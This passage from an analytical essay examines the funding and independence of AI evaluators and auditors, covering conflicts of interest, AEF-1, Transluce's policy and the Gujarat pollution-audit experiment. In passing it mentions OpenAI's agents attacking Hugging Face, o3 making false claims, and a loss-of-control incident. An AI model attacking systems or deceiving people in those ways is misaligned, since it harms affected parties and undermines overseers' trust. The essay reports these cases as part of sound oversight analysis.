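So the comparison needs more than 400 audits, and Birhane and colleagues found only 341 academic ones in five years. Those audits covered very different systems and questions, which would make a fair comparison even harder. It would be more practical to give several teams with different funders the same unchanging model, and have each team register its methods before starting. Differences in their findings would then be much easier to trace to the teams' choices.

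### New America and Google

Because few such tests exist, most arguments about influence concern individual cases. New America, a Washington think tank, had received $21 million over the years from Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company. The think tank also housed Open Markets, a programme led by Barry Lynn that criticised monopolies.

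The Intercept (2017) published emails between Lynn and Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive. In June 2016, Open Markets was organising a conference on monopolies with Senator Elizabeth Warren as the main speaker. Slaughter was about to meet Google's top lobbyist and wanted to know why no one had warned Google. She told Lynn to "just THINK about how you are imperilling funding for others".

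A year later, Open Markets issued a short statement applauding the EU's $2.7 billion fine against Google. The New York Times reported that Schmidt complained to Slaughter, and New America temporarily took the statement off its website. Within days Slaughter told Lynn that his programme would have to leave, and in August she fired him.

Slaughter denied that Google had lobbied for this. In a statement from New America (2017), she said Google had known Open Markets' views for years and that she fired Lynn for repeatedly refusing to meet the think tank's standards of openness and collegiality. A Google spokesperson told The Intercept Schmidt had never threatened to cut off funding and that the company had no role in the decision.

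The emails don't establish why Slaughter fired Lynn. New America kept his programme for a year after the conference, which supports her account, but the timing of his firing in 2017 supports his. The 2016 email shows that she was worried about how Google would react to an event critical of monopolies, and a chief executive's worry about future donations can give a donor influence without any threat.

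### Joan Donovan and Harvard

Joan Donovan led a project on technology and social change at Harvard's Kennedy School. In October 2021 she began planning a research archive of the internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen had disclosed. That December, Harvard received $500 million for an AI centre from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Facebook's founder and his wife. The school later closed Donovan's project, and in December 2023 she asked state and federal authorities to investigate "inappropriate influence", as Fortune (2023) reported.

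Donovan also accused Meta of pressuring the school's dean, Douglas Elmendorf. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Elmendorf had been the university adviser of Sheryl Sandberg, then Meta's chief operating officer, and attended her wedding four days before he moved to close the project.

The Kennedy School called Donovan's account "full of inaccuracies and baseless insinuations", according to The Star's *Whistleblower allegation* (2023). It said that a faculty member had to lead any such project and that Donovan was not on the faculty (Times Higher Education's *Harvard accused of pushing out scholar to please Facebook founder* (2023) covers the dispute). A spokesman told The Harvard Crimson (2023) that the school had not fired her, had given the project more than a year to wind down, and had kept most of her team in new roles. Researchers at the Kennedy School later published an archive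 of the Facebook documents, which counts against the idea that Harvard wanted to suppress them.

Several of Donovan's former colleagues also disputed her version of events in an investigation that The Chronicle of Higher Education published in 2024, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Joan Donovan*.

The timing is suggestive, but Harvard receives gifts all the time, so a project there will often close within a year or two of one. How the school applied its faculty rule to other projects would be better evidence. Donovan's case would be much stronger if the school had let other staff lead projects that didn't trouble a donor.

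### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed at about the same time that OpenAI had paid for the problems. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about its involvement.

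This raised the worry that a model trained on the problems and answers could score well without being good at mathematics. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch should have been more open. He said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had downloaded the problems only after its training data was final. Epoch also arranged to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems.

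When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, the model scored about 10%. OpenAI had announced results for a different version, and may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems, so Epoch's result doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated. Epoch did publish a number its funder can't have welcomed, which is some evidence that its findings were independent.

Keeping the funding secret did more damage than the funding itself. If Epoch had named OpenAI as the funder in November, readers could have judged the 25% score with that in mind, and the mathematicians could have decided whether they wanted to contribute.

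### The UN's AI panel

The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest on its scientific panel on AI in September 2026, after Ahmed investigated the panel's ties to AI companies' funders for Byline Times. Earlier, in the Tech Policy Press article *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and had published no declarations of its members' interests. They added that this was "not evidence of capture". Tech Policy Press disclosed that it had also taken Omidyar Network money.

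The UN points to its procedures in its defence. Its *FAQ* on the panel says the 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) says the UN assessed these interests before nominating anyone and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. Outsiders can't check how well this worked while the declarations stay private.

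The panel's published work doesn't appear to favour OpenAI. Four days before Ahmed's article, the panel released a brief on the Hugging Face incident, described in the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI agents can do.

But donors who worry about catastrophic AI risk might welcome a brief about losing control of AI, even one that criticises a company they also financed. Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel's earlier report gave much more space to catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, and that this matched the interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They didn't question those members' integrity. They wanted the panel to explain how it chose its priorities, which would help readers judge whether it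 had weighed the evidence or followed its members' interests.

### Evaluators and AI wealth

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) discusses the groups that test the most advanced models, focusing on the AI Evaluator Forum, whose open letter demanded that embedded evaluators be independent. Bak-Coleman says that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that set up or support evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley, who runs Forum member Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a charity linked to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its money).

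METR, another member, tests for conflicts of interest by asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole network and suggests imagining that the companies were BP and Shell. Few people would then call an evaluator independent just because a charity had passed on the money. Bak-Coleman expects the objection that the donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles or that former employees have sold theirs, and replies that the structure matters more than any individual's intentions and that the public has to be able to trust it.

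The best reply is what these evaluators have published. METR staff helped document the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, Transluce reported o3's false claims, and Apollo complained in public about its access to OpenAI. The evaluators' donors are paying people to look for harm, whereas oil companies have a reason to fund researchers who play down the harm their products do. Bak-Coleman's essay maps connections but doesn't identify a finding that they distorted.

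This reply defends an evaluator's findings better than its choice of questions. A donor with a fortune in AI may sincerely want to know whether a model will deceive its users, but be less interested in whether a few companies should have so much power. An evaluator can report honestly on everything it tests and still not study the second question. Readers also can't tell from published findings what an evaluator decided not to pursue.

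Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for a public regulator that gets most of its budget from industry fees, so they too depend on money from the companies they inspect. But the plants must by law keep paying even after a bad report, while AI donors can stop giving. That makes an evaluator's dependence on a few donors more worrying than the fact that the money came from AI.

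### Critics with funders of their own

Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google has used the funding argument too, questioning the Campaign for Accountability's criticism because Oracle, which stood to gain from hurting Google, was paying for it. Researchers whose funders want to restrain technology companies can face the same suspicion.

One criticism of foundation-funded researchers is that advocacy shapes their findings. A foundation worried about the power of AI developers is likely to choose applicants who share the worry, and those researchers will look for harm more often than for benefits. They may prefer a strict test, lead with the most alarming number and lose interest in an audit that finds nothing. Consistent with this criticism, Mozilla's most quoted finding about YouTube was weaker evidence than it sounded. The Trinity lab says it wants to dismantle harmful technologies, and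 a study that found no harm in a chatbot app would do little to advance that aim.

Members of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research refuse money from large technology companies, which removes one conflict of interest. But a researcher who depends on a few foundations also has a reason to keep them happy.

These researchers have a good defence. Foundations don't usually make money when an audit goes badly for a company, whereas Oracle might have. The researchers also often publish enough for others to find their mistakes, as ProPublica did with its COMPAS data. Some critics also publish results that help the company, as AI Forensics did when it reported that X's restrictions on Grok had reduced the problem on X.

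Amazon and Northpointe both had the money and motive to look for mistakes in critical audits of their products, and both published detailed objections. Audits that praise a product seldom get such a hostile reading, so mistakes in the company's favour are more likely to go unnoticed. This difference in scrutiny makes critics' published findings easier to trust, though it can't reveal audits they never published.

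It can be hard to tell from a funder's reputation which way its money would bias research. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* lists Coefficient Giving among the backers of Tarbell, a centre that supports journalism about AI, and groups Coefficient Giving with AI's critics. Bak-Coleman treats the same kind of philanthropy as an extension of the AI industry. Both descriptions are partly true, because Coefficient Giving's main donors have invested in Anthropic and also fund research into how AI could go wrong.

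## Rules meant to protect independence, and how well they work

### Refusing company money

If researchers take no money from a company, it can't threaten to cut off their funding. The AI Now Institute refuses corporate donations, and members of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research refuse money from large technology companies. The rule is easy to understand, but it means giving up income, such as Google's grants to early-career researchers, which a professor who follows the rule has to turn down.

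Turning down developers' support is more expensive for groups that test AI systems than for groups like AI Now, which mostly needs to pay salaries. Someone testing an AI agent may have to run it thousands of times on long tasks, and the developer charges for every run. METR has never accepted money from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses "significant free tokens" from developers (tokens are the small units of text they charge for). If a developer stopped providing these, METR would have to raise more money or run fewer tests.

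METR's rule on employees is strict, and Transluce would have lost more than a third of its 2025 revenue under it. METR's supporters still include Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and people from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. Neither tie gives a developer any say in METR's work. An evaluator that also refused donors with indirect ties like these would have trouble finding large ones.

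Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite approach. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the group says it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, as they would in an established industry. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome and any other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

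Fees make Apollo less dependent on donors, but an evaluator of advanced models has only a few possible customers. If three developers each supplied a third of its income, offending one could cost it a third of its budget, even if no payment depended on its findings. METR doesn't have that problem, but both groups need developers' permission to study unreleased models.

### Transluce's policy

Transluce accepts some money with ties to developers and tries to limit the effects through disclosure and recusal (keeping people with a conflict of interest out of the work). It last updated its policy in November 2026.

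| What the policy requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| No funder may have editorial control or forbid a subject of research | A company that gives access instead of money can still restrict publication |
| Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their employees | There is no upper limit on that share |
| Transluce discloses when someone paid for an evaluation, and makes the developer do the same | It doesn't have to disclose the amount |
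| Transluce discloses free computing and similar help in the research that used it | It could still come to rely on the help |
| Staff, board members and contractors report possible conflicts, and Transluce recuses them or checks their work more closely | Transluce decides which of the two is enough in most cases |
| Nobody who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, may evaluate its systems | "Significant" has no definition, and former employees don't have to wait |
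| Each evaluation discloses funding from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees | Readers have to judge how much the funding matters |
| Transluce itself holds no shares in developers | Its donors may hold them |

The first clause didn't prevent the restrictions on publication in Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, because OpenAI isn't one of its funders.

The automatic recusal rule also doesn't cover evaluations of a company's competitors. A researcher with a large holding of Anthropic shares couldn't evaluate Claude but could evaluate ChatGPT, although a bad result for OpenAI might make those shares more valuable. The researcher would have to report the conflict, and Transluce could then recuse them, but the policy doesn't require this.

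The clause on paid evaluations is unusually useful because it also applies to the developer. Without it, a company could pay for a test and then present the result to a regulator as the unpaid work of a disinterested outsider.

### Does disclosure work?

Many researchers don't disclose their ties, as Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues found in research on social media. Even proper disclosure can backfire.

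In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it briefly and getting advice from someone who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned more when the volunteer guessed accurately suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the volunteer guessed high suggested about $20 if they didn't have to reveal this, and about $24 if they did.

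The volunteers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses ended up slightly higher than those of volunteers who didn't know about it. The advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate, or they may have expected the discount and tried to cancel it.

These advisers were strangers who would never meet the volunteers again, while an evaluator has a reputation to protect. The advisers also couldn't get rid of their conflict of interest. In a later experiment by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. An organisation choosing its donors is closer to this second situation. Disclosure may therefore do more good by discouraging conflicts than by helping readers correct for them.

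### A shared standard for evaluators

If every evaluator writes its own policy, readers have to learn what each one leaves out. On 4 December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published a common standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, with a checklist for evaluators to complete. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded the forum and chairs it, so evaluators wrote the rules they apply to themselves. The forum lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which studies biological risks, as early adopters.

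Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the company providing the AI system has not exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish a conflict of interest policy and follow it. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts clearly, and includes specific questions, such as whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. The forum's open letter of September 2026 adds conditions on payment and publication.

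After Bak-Coleman's essay on who funds the forum's members, people involved in the project replied by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman responded with a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which argues that the standard, at about 19 pages, misses conflicts of interest that medical journals cover in one page. Nearly all of the standard's 39 references are about AI, although other fields have studied conflicts of interest for decades.

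| Possible conflict | What AEF-1 specifically covers | A rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Work for the company | Work at the same time as the evaluation | The journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months |
| Influence from a competitor | Disclosure of a competitor's shareholding, with no explicit ban on a competitor's control | Two American heart associations count ties to makers of competing products, and panel members with such ties can't vote on the recommendations affected |
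| Relatives | Shares held by a spouse, partner or dependant | Medical journal editors treat personal relationships in general as a possible conflict |
| Donors' investments | No disclosure | Medical journals usually ask who funded a study, but not what the funder owns |

AEF-1's rule on donors is therefore no weaker than ordinary practice in medicine. A stricter rule may make sense for AI, because so many of an evaluator's possible donors made their money in the industry it evaluates. The criticism about past work is much stronger, because almost every journal asks about past work and the checklist question could easily be extended to cover the previous few years.

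Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, takes funding from his father's charity, and accepts a job at the company while he is evaluating it. The company had also asked his father to invest. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal these conflicts. But the general duty to disclose potential conflicts plainly applies, so he would break the standard by not disclosing them. The gap is mainly in the checklist. It matters because busy people tend to answer only the questions they are asked, and because outsiders can check a specific answer more easily than a general promise.

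The essay also describes a researcher who consulted for OpenAI on whether AI could be used to persuade people, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and is credited in a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. Neither example shows that anyone changed a finding, but readers would still want to know about these ties.

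Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November 2026. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it. AEF-1 wouldn't prevent Goodfire from assessing OpenAI, even if Anthropic controlled Goodfire, though nothing public suggests that it does.

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't address evaluators' hope of future access. This may be the hardest problem for any code of conduct, because an evaluator can't disclose or sell an invitation it hasn't received. To solve it, a developer would have to commit to the next evaluation in advance, or somebody else would have to decide who gets access.

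### METR's assessment of Anthropic

One of Bak-Coleman's examples is METR's 5 November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is the disclosures section of METR's report, so METR appears to have disclosed them voluntarily. "No" was also the correct answer to the question as written. The example therefore shows that the question was badly framed, but not that METR hid anything.

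The conflict remained, because someone who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy it. Whether the conflict fails METR's own reasonable-outsider test probably depends on what this person did. A minor role in a large team would worry few people. If this person drafted the conclusions, METR should have taken that person off the assessment or had a colleague redo that part of the analysis.

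Redaction was a larger problem for readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than one evaluator's career plans. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and the report discloses that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

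Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the material could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible for a report on how a company uses AI to build better AI. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion. Because METR has the right to describe the redactions, readers can know that they are taking its judgement partly on trust. Anthropic could reduce the trust needed by showing the same evidence to a second evaluator or agreeing to release it after a fixed time.

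### An experiment with factory inspectors

Refusal, disclosure and recusal all leave the company free to choose who examines it. An auditor who wants to be chosen again has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody mentions it. The best evidence on how to change this incentive comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Gujarat required many factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Each factory picked and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

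The researchers put 233 of the factories, chosen at random, into the new system and left the others in the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting factories pick their own. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements. Independent technicians then measured the pollution again at a random selection of factories, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

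The old system was almost useless. Its auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but back-checks showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a pollution standard. Many firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one. The false reports were therefore a response to how auditors were hired and paid, and replacing a few dishonest auditors wouldn't have solved the problem.

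Factories in the new system also cut their emissions, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were also most at risk from the regulator, since it could shut a plant down.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. A common fund without random assignment or back-checks might achieve much less.

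### Who would pay and assign AI auditors?

Several proposals for AI would make some of these changes. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the leading companies pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, would help start it. An evaluator paid by the fund would no longer depend on one company's fee, but might depend on the industry as a whole. If contributions were voluntary, the companies could also stop paying after a year of bad results. A compulsory levy controlled by people from outside the industry would fix both problems.

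The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit evaluators, fund them and protect their independence. It would replace a system in which companies either test their own products or choose the vendor that does. Combining these roles would be efficient, but an evaluator in a dispute with the clearinghouse could lose both its accreditation and its income, so it would need a way to appeal to someone outside the clearinghouse.

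In their 2022 study of audits in other industries, Raji, Xu and colleagues proposed an oversight board to accredit AI auditors and decide who gets access to what. They also called for a national incident reporting system, which would let auditors choose what to examine based on where people were being harmed, instead of waiting for a company to suggest a subject.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also want an "auditor of auditors". They would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to observe a cooling-off period when moving between audit work and industry, in either direction. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would be among the first to face these rules and to benefit from a larger market for audits.

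One model for overseeing AI auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed and its accounts turned out to be false. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can fine or ban them, and a compulsory levy pays for most of its work. But each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors select audits partly by risk, so the share among all audits was probably lower. The finding still suggests that supervising auditors isn't enough by itself, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent study of ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

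### What carries over from Gujarat

The regulator in Gujarat dealt with hundreds of factories and many auditors. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and only a few organisations can test them for deception or loss of control. If only two evaluators were qualified for a job, random assignment would still give the company its favourite half the time. Both would also expect to work with the same company again soon.

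Random assignment would still help a little, because evaluators could no longer get more work by pleasing the company. The rules would have to bar companies from refusing an assigned evaluator, or at least require them to give their reasons publicly. Otherwise, companies would keep refusing evaluators known to be tough.

Back-checks, in which a second team repeats a random sample of an evaluator's tests, may be easier to copy. If the team repeats one in five tests and the evaluator has falsified ten results, the team has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of repeating at least one of the falsified tests. The team would need access to the same version of the model and would have to allow for normal variation between runs.

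Back-checks are less useful when the evaluator must use judgement. A pollution reading is either above or below the limit, but METR's evidence about AI research at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, so two teams could honestly disagree about it.

Gujarat's system would fit hiring software better. New York City requires employers to get a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools from an independent auditor. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped to develop or use the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the company still picks and pays the auditor. The core of the audit is a set calculation comparing how often a tool selects people from different groups. Many employers use such tools, so the city could assign auditors at random and have someone repeat a sample of the calculations. It could also leave some employers in the present system for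 a year to test whether the change makes a difference.

Honest reports would improve the tools only if someone acted on them. The factories that cut their emissions knew that the regulator would read the audits and could shut the factories down.

### What the White House Accord and the EU require

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the White House Accord pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge is voluntary, and companies are choosing their own assessors. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complained of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the AI auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain if accreditation became compulsory. Desai's question still needs an answer, however, if each company can decide who counts as independent.

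Under Anthropic's published criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, so it can meet the criterion on dependence. But in December 2025 it announced a commercial partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would rule out evaluators that have other significant business with the company, which would probably exclude Accenture.

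The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year, a requirement that will also apply to ChatGPT. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditing firm can't have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell it any for the next 12. A company must change auditors after using the same one for ten years in a row.

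These rules cover the recent consulting work that AEF-1's checklist misses, at least for the firm as a whole. They don't stop an accounting firm from selling tax advice to the company it audits, and that advice may be worth much more than the audit. The company also still chooses its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat used to.

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, differently. Companies that build the riskiest of these models can sign a voluntary code of practice. Signing commits them to bring in qualified outside evaluators unless an exception applies, but the companies choose the evaluators. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be, which the European Commission describes in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

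But the Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules that would give the Commission access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, along with every level of access the company gives its own employees. Experts appointed this way wouldn't need funding or an invitation from the company.

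The Commission can use this power only in certain circumstances, such as when a company's documents don't show whether it has complied or when there are signs of a systemic risk, so the power can't replace routine testing. The experts would also need their own conflict-of-interest rules, because many of the people who know how to examine a model's weights learned to do it at an AI company.
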